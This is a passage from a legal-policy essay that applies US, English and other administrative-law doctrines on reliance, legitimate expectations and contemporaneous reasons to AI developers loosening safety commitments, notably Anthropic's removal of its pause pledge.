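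These clauses restrict the result rather than require better reasons, so the Department of Energy could not have saved its weaker standard with a better explanation. The appliance model would suit very few AI safeguards, because knowledge of what works changes so quickly. The Clean Air Act's idea of equivalent protection is more attractive, since it would let a developer swap one safeguard for another. However, regulators can add up pollution in tons, whereas there is no common unit for comparing AI safeguards such as a misuse filter and a lock on the server room. Equivalence would work best where both safeguards address the same threat and testers can try to defeat each of them.

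### Should loosening be harder?

The best argument for stricter scrutiny when a developer loosens a rule is that the harm can be irreversible. People may die if a necessary safeguard is missing for a year, while keeping an unnecessary one for that long would cost the developer some money and make the product somewhat less convenient for users.

Those who gain from a safeguard are also less likely to defend it. Each member of the public gets a slightly lower chance of disaster, which is rarely worth a lawsuit, while the company that wants the change can hire lawyers. The airbag case was unusual because insurers, including State Farm, stood to save money if fewer people got hurt. AI safeguards may not have a defender with a similar financial interest.

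Who proposes the change may also matter. Breyer argued that courts should watch independent agencies such as the FCC carefully because voters can't readily remove their members. Scalia answered that such agencies still respond to pressure from Congress, which had pushed the FCC to get tougher. Voters have even less control over an AI developer than over an independent agency, and the developer profits directly from relaxing its own rules.

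But if a duty makes safeguards harder to loosen than to tighten, even mistaken ones tend to stay, and over time a developer's staff may spend more of their effort on tests that find nothing. Regulators benefit from experience only if they can change rules in response to it. Strict duties may also discourage companies from making promises at all.

Opponents of stricter scrutiny can add that too much regulation may do as much harm as too little. For example, fruit-flavored e-cigarettes attract teenagers to nicotine, but e-cigarettes may also give smokers a safer alternative to cigarettes, so keeping a product off the market is not obviously the cautious choice. An AI filter that blocks dangerous biology may also block a vaccine researcher. If both kinds of error do comparable damage, there is no reason to guard against only one.

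Legal scholars have mostly argued about change in general rather than loosening. William Buzbee, in *The Tethered President* (2018), defends the requirement that agencies justify inconsistency and thinks it would be unwise to rework it. Kozel and Pojanowski would have courts defer substantially to an agency that changes course on policy grounds, but decide afresh when the agency claims to have found a new meaning in an old law. Neither approach depends on whether the new rule is stricter than the one it replaces.

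### Two calculations

Suppose that lacking a safeguard when the danger is real does 20 times as much harm as keeping it when there is no danger. If a needless safeguard does 1 unit of harm and *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the expected harm is 20*p* without the safeguard and 1 − *p* with it. The safeguard is worth having when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

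The threshold is the same whether or not the safeguard is already in place. Adding it requires showing that the chance of danger is above 4.8%, and removing it requires showing that the chance is below 4.8%, which means being more than 95% confident that the removal is safe. Removal looks far harder to justify because the stakes are lopsided, not because it loosens a rule.

The burden of making a change complicates this slightly. If any switch is half as burdensome as a needless safeguard, adding the safeguard is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above about 7.1%, and removing it is worthwhile only when the chance is below about 2.4%. Between those figures, it is better to leave things as they are. This supports Justice John Paul Stevens's plea for stability in his own dissent in *Fox*, but it weighs against adding a safeguard as well as removing one.

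The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of 20. If wrongly dropping a safeguard is as bad as wrongly keeping it, the threshold is 50%, and a developer may drop a safeguard that is slightly more likely than not to be useless. People who disagree about whether overregulation is as bad as underregulation are therefore disagreeing about this ratio. The ratio can differ between safeguards, and it should be much higher for the security of a dangerous model than for the date of a report.

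The calculation also treats the chance of danger as known, but the developer usually knows more about it than anyone else, and outsiders have to decide how far to believe what they are told. Suppose that 100 of 200 proposed loosenings are safe, and that developers always call the safe ones safe. If they also call 60% of the unsafe ones safe, they give 160 assurances, of which 100 are true, so outsiders can be 62.5% confident in any one of them. If they call only 10% of the unsafe ones safe, they give 110 assurances, of which 100 are true, and that confidence rises to about 91%.

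At stakes of 20 to 1, removing the rule requires confidence above 95%, so even the more reliable proposer's word is not enough. Only a proposer who called fewer than 5% of unsafe loosenings safe could be believed without evidence. The more reliable proposer could make up the difference with test results a little over twice as likely if the loosening was safe as if it was not. The less reliable one would need results more than 12 times as likely. These figures depend heavily on the starting odds. If nine in ten proposed loosenings were safe, the less reliable proposer's word would give about 94% confidence that a loosening was safe, and the more reliable one's about 99%.

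### What can justify treating loosening differently

A developer's self-interest is the clearest justification for requiring stronger reasons to loosen a safeguard than to adopt it. Developers usually save money when they loosen their own safeguards and spend money when they tighten them, so outsiders have more reason to doubt a developer's claim that a loosening is safe. The same doubt should apply to a tightening that benefits the company, for example by helping it write a standard that its rivals can't afford to meet. NHTSA did not sell cars and the FCC did not sell airtime, which is one reason that using the same standard for both changes suits agencies better than companies. Agencies can still favor the industries they regulate, so the difference is one of degree.

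A legislature could therefore use the same threshold for adding and removing safeguards, based on the harm a mistake would do. When the proposer stands to gain from a change, the legislature could also require evidence that someone with no stake in the outcome can check. For most AI safeguards, this would make loosening harder in practice, but a developer with good evidence could still do it.

Whether the harm can be reversed also matters, because it determines whether a developer can learn from a mistake. A company that relaxes a filter on a model it runs itself can quickly restore the filter if misuse rises, so a short trial may be the best way to find out whether it does. If the company relaxes security and someone steals the model, restoring the security won't get the model back, so the company needs evidence before it makes the change.

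## Weighing the interests of people who relied on the old rule

Dropping a safeguard can hurt people who planned around it, even when the developer has good evidence that it no longer needs the safeguard. Someone may have taken a job or written a law assuming the safeguard would last. American lawyers call what these people stand to lose a reliance interest.

When an agency changes its policy, courts look at who relied on the old one, whether their reliance was reasonable, how much they would lose, and whether the agency weighed that loss before deciding. The agency may still conclude that the change is worth it. Courts fault the agency when it never considered the loss, or noticed it but said nothing useful about it.

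### Overtime at the car dealership

Service advisers at car dealerships listen to customers' complaints about their cars and sell them repairs. Federal law generally requires overtime pay, but since 1966 it has exempted any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" mainly engaged in selling or servicing cars. In 1970 the Labor Department issued a regulation saying that the exemption did not cover service advisers. After several courts disagreed, the department reversed its position in a 1978 opinion letter. In 1987 it confirmed the new position in a staff handbook and promised to correct the regulation as soon as practicable, but it did not propose a correction until 2008. Its final rule in 2011 instead excluded advisers from the exemption, so dealers again owed them overtime.

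Five current and former advisers sued a Mercedes-Benz dealership near Los Angeles for unpaid overtime. They said they worked eleven hours a day, at least five days a week, and earned only commissions. The Ninth Circuit sided with them because it deferred to the 2011 regulation. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

In the Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), Justice Kennedy wrote for six justices that the regulation deserved no deference. Dealers and advisers had negotiated pay for decades on the understanding that the exemption applied. The new reading could force dealers to redo their pay plans and expose them to large claims. The department knew this because the dealers' association had said so in a comment, which the department mentioned in its rule. But it answered only that the statute "does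 not include such positions" and that its interpretation was reasonable. Kennedy thought such a short explanation might be enough in other circumstances, but not after decades of reliance.

Justice Ginsburg agreed, but stressed in a concurrence, which FindLaw reproduces, that the Court was not applying a heightened standard to changes of policy. The two dissenters also thought the regulation deserved no deference, and wanted to settle the statute's meaning at once. When the case came back in 2018, the justices held by five votes to four that service advisers are exempt, as SCOTUSblog's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* records. The dealers therefore won in the end because of what the statute meant, and their reliance had only stopped the department's reading from deciding the case. (The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so agencies no longer have that deference to lose.)

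The Court treated the dealers' reliance as serious even though they had relied on a letter and a handbook that contradicted the regulation still in force. People can sensibly plan around a policy that is not legally binding. This matters for AI safety frameworks because developers mostly describe them as voluntary.

### The end of DACA

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). People who had come to the United States as children without legal status could apply for a renewable two-year period in which the government would not deport them. They also became eligible for work permits and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people took part. DHS created the program through a memorandum, without public comment (Wolfman, 2021, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*).

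Two years later DHS announced a similar program for up to 4.3 million parents of citizens and permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbors, blocked it as unlawful. In September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised DHS that DACA had the same legal defects. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ended DACA the next day. People whose protection was due to expire within six months could apply for one more renewal, and everyone else's would expire without renewal.

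In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court voted five to four to set aside DHS's decision to end DACA. Nobody disputed that DHS could end the program. "All parties agree that it may," Chief Justice Roberts wrote (quoted in Fishman, 2023, *(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance*). The parties disagreed about whether DHS had followed the proper procedure.

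Duke had to accept the Attorney General's view of the law. But the Fifth Circuit had objected to the benefits, which it distinguished from the decision to hold off deportation. Duke could have ended the benefits and kept the protection from deportation, which was the center of the program, but she did not discuss that option. Roberts compared this omission to the airbag case, in which NHTSA had used a problem with seat belts as a reason to drop airbags too. The omission alone made the decision arbitrary.

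Duke had also failed to consider the recipients' reliance. They had enrolled in degrees, started careers and bought homes. The government replied that the 2012 memorandum expressly conferred no substantive rights and offered only two years at a time. Roberts accepted that these features might weaken the recipients' claim, but held that DHS had to consider them first. DHS could have considered a longer wind-down, or later end dates for people in the middle of a degree, military service or medical treatment, though it did not have to adopt any of these. It could have decided that the recipients' interests were weak, or that other concerns outweighed them, so long as it actually made that judgment.

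DHS had by then tried to repair the explanation. A trial judge in Washington had given it 90 days to issue a fuller one, and Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, could either make a new decision with new reasons or explain Duke's reasons more fully. She left Duke's decision in place but defended it partly on new grounds, nine months after it was made. She also argued that the recipients' reliance did not outweigh the doubts about DACA's legality. The Court refused to consider the new reasons. Justice Kavanaugh would have considered them and found them sufficient, according to Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. He has a point that DHS could have put much the same text in a new decision. But under his approach, an agency could end a program and consider the people in it only after they had sued.

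Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, objected that DACA had been unlawful from the start. In his view, an agency may end an unlawful program without giving a further policy reason, even if people have relied on it. He complained that the majority had created a class of memoranda that "cannot be undone" without reasons that satisfy the Court (quoted by Oyez).

Thomas's argument is strong against the claim that reliance should keep an unlawful program going forever, but weaker against what Roberts required. Even if the benefits had to end, someone still had to decide how quickly to end them and what to do with the part of the program that the Fifth Circuit had treated separately. The Court never ruled on whether DACA was lawful.

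### Who relied on the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which raised the same issues without a court to settle them. According to Williams and Freund's summary, the company's main reasons concerned careless rivals and bad incentives, not the people who had planned around the promise.

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's (2026) defence of the new policy, aysja complained that many people had relied on the old promise and were "making career decisions on the basis of" it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result.

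Some specifics exist, but most concern what Anthropic's staff said rather than what anyone did in response. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the same discussion that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He did not believe them, so he can attest to the promise but did not rely on it himself. He also described people who assumed that China could not steal Anthropic's models because the company had committed to protecting them against state hackers. He had told them that such protection was unachievable, and he thinks the assumption led some of them to make bad strategic decisions. If he is right, people can lose a good deal by relying on a promise that nobody could have kept. This is a problem for any developer that borrows Thomas's argument to claim that an unworkable commitment never counted.

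The best evidence about employees comes from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints an exchange between Thomas and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the company had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were open to stricter ones. He suspected, but couldn't confirm, that it had also used them to raise money. Thomas agreed that the policy had played "some role" in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. He said the commitments were meant to help turn such rules into law, not to head off regulation. He declined to discuss fundraising. He also thought that Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had shown poor judgment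 in making the early commitments sound so firm.

How far the promise changed what people did is much harder to establish. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved to plans built on conditional commitments, under which a developer slows down if its models pass a danger threshold. Karnofsky answered that work on testing models for dangerous abilities had begun earlier and had always attracted more resources. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the proportions, and estimated that the policy accounted for perhaps 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic. An honest record of reliance will include many rough, disputed estimates like these.

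### "A living document"

Anthropic can answer that nobody should have relied on a policy it could rewrite. In version 3.0 it wrote that it had "always intended" the policy to be a living document, and the previous version had an exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky makes the same point, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

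Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then shares them after invoking a clause that lets it change its privacy policy. Most users would feel cheated, even though the clause was there. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy. He now says he was describing what the text required, not predicting that it would never change.

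Roberts's treatment of the DACA memorandum seems about right here. A warning that a policy may change weakens, but does not eliminate, the case for relying on it. A reader of the old RSP should have expected Anthropic to adjust thresholds and deadlines. But as aysja argued, it was much less obvious that the company might entirely remove the link between danger and pausing. The reader's claim is also stronger if an employee personally assured them that the promise was firm.

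How much warning people had also matters. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and Thomas says that many staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months. So employees had some warning, but an applicant who accepted a job in January 2026 because of the promise to pause may not have known that the company was preparing to drop it. Once a developer is seriously considering weakening a commitment, it should at least stop using that commitment to recruit people or reassure officials.

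### What a developer could write down

A duty to explain could require a developer to list the groups that may have relied on a commitment before deciding to loosen it. For each group, the developer would record what it told them, what they did as a result, what they would lose, and whether a transition would help. For a promise like the one to pause, the list might begin like this.

| Group | What they may have done | What they could lose | What might help |
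|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Joined, or turned down other work | Time and career options, and their reason for being there | Early notice, and a period for leaving on good terms |
| Governments | Based laws on the company's framework, or postponed stricter ones | Protection that they assumed the framework would provide | Notice early enough to amend the law |
| Rivals | Copied the commitment and paid for it | Sales to a competitor that no longer bears the same costs | Advance notice, or talks about changing together |
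| Customers | Chose the product for its safeguards | The cost of switching, or of adding their own protection | Keeping the old terms until contracts end |
| Critics and donors | Held back criticism, or funded related work | Influence and money that they can't get back | Little, beyond a frank admission |

Lawmakers, rival developers and customers have reliance claims of different strengths. OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed frameworks after Anthropic, and laws in California and New York now require them, as Zvi notes. But Karnofsky observes that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause, so lawmakers relied more on companies having frameworks than on this particular promise. Lawmakers still lose something if a law requires a company to follow its own framework and the company can then weaken that framework. Rivals have a weaker claim, since they can usually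 revise their own policies. Customers hardly came up in the debate over version 3.0, and a developer would have to check its contracts to find out whether any of them cared about the promise.

Karnofsky's request for specifics is fair, but Anthropic is better placed to supply them than its critics are. It has its recruiting messages, notes of meetings with officials and presentations to investors. It could also survey its employees anonymously about whether they would have joined without the promise. People who are annoyed about a change may exaggerate how much they had relied on the old policy, so a record from the time someone joined is better evidence than what they remember after the announcement.

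### Does reliance favor whatever came first?

Critics of reliance analysis can argue that it rewards whoever acts first. DHS created DACA by memorandum, without public comment, but had to give careful reasons for ending it. An outgoing administration could grant benefits quickly, knowing that its successor will have to account for everyone who accepted them. In *Encino*, the dealers had a trade association and could cite decades of pay plans, whereas an adviser who might have earned overtime under the new rule had nothing comparable. Reliance can also protect lax AI rules. If a developer tightens a filter, companies that built products on the looser one will truthfully say that they relied on it.

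Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat revisions as dishonorable. That loss of ambition would be a real drawback, though a more modest promise would also have misled fewer people.

The criticism is right about any test that lets reliance block a change, but it is much weaker against a test that weighs reliance as one harm among others. Suppose an old rule does 10 units more harm each year than its replacement, and dropping it at once would do 15 units of harm to the people who relied on it. If a year's notice would cut that 15 to 3, waiting would do 13 units of harm in total, slightly less than changing at once. If notice would only cut it to 8, waiting would do 18, and the change should happen now. Keeping the old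 rule would do 20 units of harm after two years and 10 more every year after that. So when the old rule is clearly worse, reliance may justify a delay, but it will rarely justify keeping the rule for good.

Many of Anthropic's critics take roughly this view. Zvi writes that essentially nobody wants the company to keep its old commitments just because it made them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. A record of who relied on the promise would make it clearer what they should be held accountable for. A drafter should also require this record when a developer tightens a commitment, because otherwise customers who depend on a lax filter will make their case in private.

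## When a public promise binds and an explanation is not enough

An American agency can usually abandon a policy if it explains itself well, even if many people relied on the policy. English courts sometimes require more. If a public body has made someone a clear promise, creating what lawyers call a legitimate expectation, judges may decide for themselves whether breaking the promise is fair. If it isn't, a good explanation won't make the decision lawful. A drafter who wants some AI safety commitments to be especially hard to drop could borrow this doctrine, although English judges rarely use it to hold a government to a large promise.

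### What counts as a promise

The usual test comes from *MFK Underwriting* (1990). Insurance underwriters argued that the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority, had agreed to tax their gains on certain bonds leniently. Lord Justice Bingham held that they could rely only on a statement that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The informal answers they had received from tax officials were not clear enough, so they lost. According to *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*, a summary of the case, a promise also had to be one the Revenue could keep without neglecting its statutory duties.

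A promise can be clear without being precise. The Privy Council's *Francis Paponette and Others v The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010) concerned minibus taxi owners in Port-of-Spain. In 1995 they agreed to move to a new stand on land that belonged to their competitor, the state bus company. They agreed after a minister assured them that the company would not control or manage them. Two years later the government gave the company that power, and from 2001 the company charged them a dollar every time they drove out.

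Trinidad's Court of Appeal thought the assurance was too vague, because nobody had said what "management" included. The Privy Council, the court in London that hears final appeals from Trinidad, asked instead how the owners would reasonably have understood it. They had always run their own affairs, so they would have expected to continue without paying a rival or asking it for a permit.

### Who can invoke it

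When a public body makes a promise to particular people, they can hold it to that promise, and their case is stronger if they are few and easy to identify. They probably don't have to show that they lost anything by relying on it. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019), Lord Kerr wrote that public bodies should not be free to drop undertakings "at whim" just because nobody can prove a loss. But he did not need to settle the point, and Lord Carnwath had earlier favored a narrower rule for promises of a benefit, which required claimants to have given something in return or acted to their detriment. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Finucane — I* (2019) describes the view that claimants need not show reliance as both the orthodox view and the better one.

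In Lord Kerr's view, the doctrine also protects decent government, because a public body damages it by breaking its word even if no one can show a loss.

### A home for life

Pamela Coughlan had been severely disabled since a car accident in 1971. The health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so in 1993 it moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House, a nursing home in Exeter, and promised that they could stay there for life. In 1998 the authority's successor decided to close Mardon House as well, because it had become too expensive.

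When Coughlan sued, the Court of Appeal had to decide how strongly to protect the promise. Lord Woolf said that a public body sometimes only has to consider an earlier promise before changing course. If it has promised to consult people, a court will make it do so unless it has an overriding reason not to. If it has promised an actual benefit, a court may weigh the unfairness of breaking the promise against the reasons for breaking it, and forbid the breach if it amounts to an abuse of power.

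The court treated the home for life as a promised benefit. The promise was very important to a few people, and keeping it would probably cost the authority only money. The judges found no public interest strong enough to justify moving Coughlan against her will, and found that the authority had weighed the competing interests badly.

The health authority might still have been able to close Mardon House. Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* quotes the judges as saying they could not predict the result if the authority offered Coughlan a reasonably equivalent home. They also accepted that an authority may decide in principle to close a home before assessing every resident's needs. But the health authority could not make this decision lawful by explaining its finances more fully. It had to find Coughlan somewhere comparable to live, or have a much better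 reason for moving her.

She paid for the case with her life savings, which came mostly from her £70,000 in damages for the accident, and got legal aid only when her savings ran out. The Independent's *Victim used life savings to fight case* reported that she would recover most of her costs. If she had lost, or had no savings, a clear promise might have done her little good.

### What justifies breaking a promise

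Judges were more cautious about enforcing promises that affected more people. *Begbie* (1999) concerned a government scheme that paid for some children to attend private schools. Before it won the 1997 election, the Labour Party said that children already in the scheme would keep their places. In office it ended the funding for some of them partway through their schooling, and a girl who lost hers sued without success. Lord Justice Laws wrote that courts should intervene less in the "macro-political field", where governments change policy for broad reasons of public interest.

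He tried to turn this into a general test in *Nadarajah* (2005), an asylum case. Under his test, a public body could break a promise only if the law required it to, or if the breach was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate public aim. He expected a breach to be harder to justify if the promise was unambiguous, if the body had made it to a specific person or group, or if they had relied on it to their detriment, and easier to justify if the decision raised wide questions of policy. He called these factors "pointers not rules". The court did not need the test or the factors to decide the case.

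In *Paponette*, the taxi owners had to prove that the government had made the promise. The government then had to identify the public interest that outweighed it and supply evidence, because often only the authority knows why it broke its word. Trinidad's government had missed the deadline for filing evidence and never explained why it made the regulations. Its lawyer argued that the judges could infer a good reason from the change of policy itself. The Privy Council answered that this would destroy the doctrine, since a government could then justify breaking any promise simply by pointing out that it had done so. The government had also failed to show that it had even considered that it was breaking a promise.

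AI legislation could use the same division of labor. An employee or a customer can find the text of a developer's commitment, but can't search the developer's files to learn why it dropped the commitment.

*Finucane* shows how much an authority can get away with when it gives its reasons. In 1989, gunmen killed Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in front of his family. Members of the security forces had colluded with the killers. In 2001 the British government agreed to hold a public inquiry if an international judge recommended one, and in 2004 the judge did. The government and the family then argued for years over its form, because a new law let ministers restrict what the public could see.

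During the 2010 election campaign, the Conservatives opposed long and costly inquiries into Northern Ireland's past. The new government consulted the family and the public, and listed the earlier commitment among the factors it would consider. One senior official wrote that he could not "really think of any argument" against a proper inquiry. Prime Minister David Cameron preferred a quicker review of the documents, and the government chose that.

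The Supreme Court held unanimously that the government had made Finucane's widow, Geraldine, a clear promise but was free to break it. Lord Kerr wrote that such a promise is difficult to enforce when a government abandons it in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. The judges found no evidence for Mrs Finucane's claim that the consultation was a sham.

This is hard to reconcile with *Paponette*. The UK Supreme Court's press summary said that Mrs Finucane had not shown bad faith or a lack of genuine policy grounds, which sounds as if she had to disprove the justification. The best way to reconcile the cases is probably that the British government had produced minutes, briefing papers and a statement to Parliament, whereas Trinidad's had produced nothing. But the Supreme Court then weighed the British government's reasons much less closely than the Court of Appeal had weighed the reasons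 in *Coughlan*.

The judges did declare that the investigations so far had failed to meet the state's duty, under the European Convention on Human Rights, to investigate the killing. No court enforced the promise, but in September 2024 another new government announced a public inquiry and gave the unfulfilled commitment as its reason.

### What other countries do

Canadian courts enforce promises about procedure but not about outcomes. If an official promises a hearing, a court may order one, but it won't order a permit just because an official promised it. In *Mount Sinai* (2001), two justices of the Supreme Court of Canada explained why they would not follow *Coughlan*, though the hospital in *Mount Sinai* won its permit on other grounds. Australia's High Court has also rejected protecting promised outcomes, because it regards choosing outcomes as the executive's job. In 2015 three of its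 justices called the idea of a legitimate expectation unhelpful, even for procedure.

European Union law protects legitimate expectations as a general principle, and EU courts can invalidate legislation that breaches it. A Dutch farmer named Mulder had accepted a payment to stop selling milk for five years. During that time, the European Community introduced milk quotas based on recent production, so he had no quota when he wanted to start again. In 1988 the Court of Justice held the rules invalid insofar as they shut out farmers like him, whom the Community had encouraged to stop. The principle gives much less protection to businesses that simply hope the rules will stay the same.

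American courts are the most reluctant to hold the government to what its officials say. Estoppel is the rule that stops a person from going back on a statement after someone has relied on it, and courts hardly ever apply it to the federal government. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an out-of-date answer, he took extra work, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court refused to restore them because the Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has authorized. The Court left open whether estoppel against the government could succeed in other kinds of cases, but noted that it had reversed every ruling it had reviewed that allowed it.

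Agencies must nevertheless follow their own regulations while they are in force. Joseph Accardi, whom the government wanted to deport, alleged that the Attorney General had decided his appeal in advance by putting him on a list of "unsavory characters." The regulations required the board hearing the appeal to use its own judgment. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force, and it gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation, which he failed to do.

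Under the *Accardi* principle, an agency may change its rules but must follow them until it does. Any duty to explain a change depends on a similar rule. If a developer may quietly disregard its safety framework, it has no need to amend it and so never has to explain an amendment.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature applied the English test to AI developers. Six universities give a developer their records of dangerous biology experiments so that it can test what its models know. In return, the developer promises each university in writing never to train a model on the records. Two years later, it wants to use the records to train the filter that blocks dangerous requests.

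The promise is clear. A filter of this kind is usually a "model", and the universities would reasonably have read the letter that way, though the developer might argue that nobody meant the word to include a filter. The developer made the promise to six identifiable institutions, which handed over sensitive records because of it. Consulting them is not enough, because the developer promised an outcome.

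The developer must now justify the breach. Its tests show that the filter catches 90% of dangerous requests without the records and 97% with them, a large gain because it would miss 3 in 100 instead of 10. If invented records, which break no promise, would bring the filter to 96%, breaking the promise would gain only one percentage point, and a judge would probably hold the developer to its promise. If invented records brought it only to 91%, the developer would have a much better case, especially if it offered to keep the trained filter on secure machines.

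Under a duty to explain, the developer could probably go ahead in both situations if it discussed the invented records honestly and gave a sensible reason for preferring the real ones. The English test matters most in the first situation, where the explanation is adequate but the breach is still unfair.

### Was the promise to pause unqualified?

Anthropic is a private company, so the English doctrine does not apply to it, but Bingham's test is still a good way to read its old pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" to hold back models whose risks the company could not keep acceptable. By itself, that wording probably passes the test. Nobody could say exactly how much risk was acceptable, but the taxi owners didn't know exactly what "management" meant either. Many readers also understood the commitment as a promise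 to pause.

The exception to Anthropic's pledge was narrower at first. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In 2024 Anthropic widened this into an exception for competitors without equivalent safeguards, and said it would press the US government to regulate if it ever used the exception. So someone who joined Anthropic in early 2024 had a firmer promise than someone who joined a year later.

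But an exception weakens a promise only in the circumstances it covers. The promise to the Finucanes depended on a judge's recommendation, and the courts treated it as unconditional once he had made one. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. If so, the exception did not apply and the pledge was still fully in force.

Anthropic's freedom to revise the policy is a bigger obstacle. In *Bhatt Murphy* (2008), Lord Justice Sedley wrote that people can't generally expect a policy to stay the same. They can expect the authority to apply it fairly while it lasts, and not to change it in a way that is unfair to those who relied on it. The first RSP already committed Anthropic to updating it regularly, and version 2.2 described good risk governance as "iterative". Anthropic's later remark that it had always intended a living document counts for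 less, because the meaning of a promise depends on what its audience could understand at the time.

A court applying the English test would therefore probably have held Anthropic to the pledge while it remained in the policy, but allowed the company to remove it by amending the policy. An employee who had a personal assurance that the pledge would last might have had a stronger case.

The same test gives mixed results for Anthropic's other wording.

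| Wording | Would it pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The old pledge, with the 2024 exception | Yes, unless a competitor triggers the exception | The exception covers a specific situation |
| Keep at least the current protections on models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, whatever rivals do (3.0) | Yes | It is definite and does not depend on competitors |
| Make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards at a comparable cost (3.0) | Mostly no | The company judges the effort and the cost |
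| "Strive to advance" recommendations for the whole industry (3.0) | No | It promises only to try |
| Safety goals that are "no hard commitments" (3.0) | No | The company expressly disclaims a promise |
| "Remain free" to pause development (3.1) | No | It keeps an option open without promising to use it |

In the newer versions, only the wording about protections Anthropic already had in place passes easily. Even with that wording, Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain those protections.

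### Objections to binding promises

A public body is supposed to avoid giving away, or "fettering", its discretion, because it holds its powers for the public and circumstances change. The ministers who refused the Finucane inquiry had just won office after criticizing such inquiries, and a binding promise would have let their predecessors overrule the voters. In Trinidad, a new government also declined to honor its predecessor's assurances, which had been made to customers of a failing insurer. Those customers lost too, in *The United Policyholders Group and Others v The Attorney General* (2016).

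This objection is much weaker for a company, which has no voters and regularly signs binding contracts. But a developer can make a promise that turns out to be dangerous, such as one to publish test methods that later prove useful to attackers. It would need a way to withdraw the promise, and the English test provides one if the public interest is strong enough.

A more serious worry is that judges would end up making policy. Lord Brown, who dissented in *Paponette*, saw nothing abusive in charging the taxi owners a reasonable fee. They already carried 90% of the passengers, and the government had moved them to reduce congestion. The majority's decision meant refunding about $8 million (nearly £1 million). Lord Brown quoted an academic's complaint that the doctrine was little more than a way to dispense "palm-tree justice", meaning whatever seems fair to the judge that day. Public Law for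 Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane — II* (2019) also argues that the doctrine needs a better foundation than judges' intuitions about good administration.

A judge deciding whether a developer must pause would have to compare the danger of its model with the danger of letting a rival get ahead. Most judges would want to avoid that comparison, and they could cite the idea of a macro-political field as a respectable reason for doing so. The doctrine would work better for smaller promises that are worth protecting but are not the ones people worry about most, such as a named tester's access to a model or an employee's right to see a risk report.

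Making promises binding would also lead developers to make vaguer ones. Their lawyers would know from *MFK* that adding "we currently intend" to a sentence may be enough to make it unenforceable. Anthropic turned several firm-sounding commitments into recommendations even though no court was threatening to enforce them, and the threat of enforcement would give other companies another reason to do the same. A legislature could require unqualified promises on certain subjects, but it would then be setting the safeguards itself.

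Putting time limits on promises might help. The Privy Council accepted that a promise made for a fixed period stops binding when the period ends. A developer unwilling to promise outside testing indefinitely might promise it for two years, and a job applicant or an official would then know how long they could count on it.

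## Requiring the real reasons at the time of the decision

A developer could satisfy a duty to explain by loosening a safeguard first and working out a justification later, or by publishing a respectable reason and keeping the real one to itself. American courts have rules against agencies doing either. They judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and they can set the decision aside if the stated reason was a pretext that hid the real one. Courts routinely apply the rule against late reasons but find pretext much less often.

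### The Chenery rule

In the late 1930s, the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, were reorganizing it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC considered their plans, the managers bought almost 8% of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. In the new company, those shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. But it made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, because it thought the courts had long forbidden such trading by people in positions of trust.

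In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter explained for the Supreme Court that the courts had not established the rule on which the SEC had based its order. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the Commission's long experience of how managers can manipulate a reorganization. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC could have acted on that experience. But it had not done so in this order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground.

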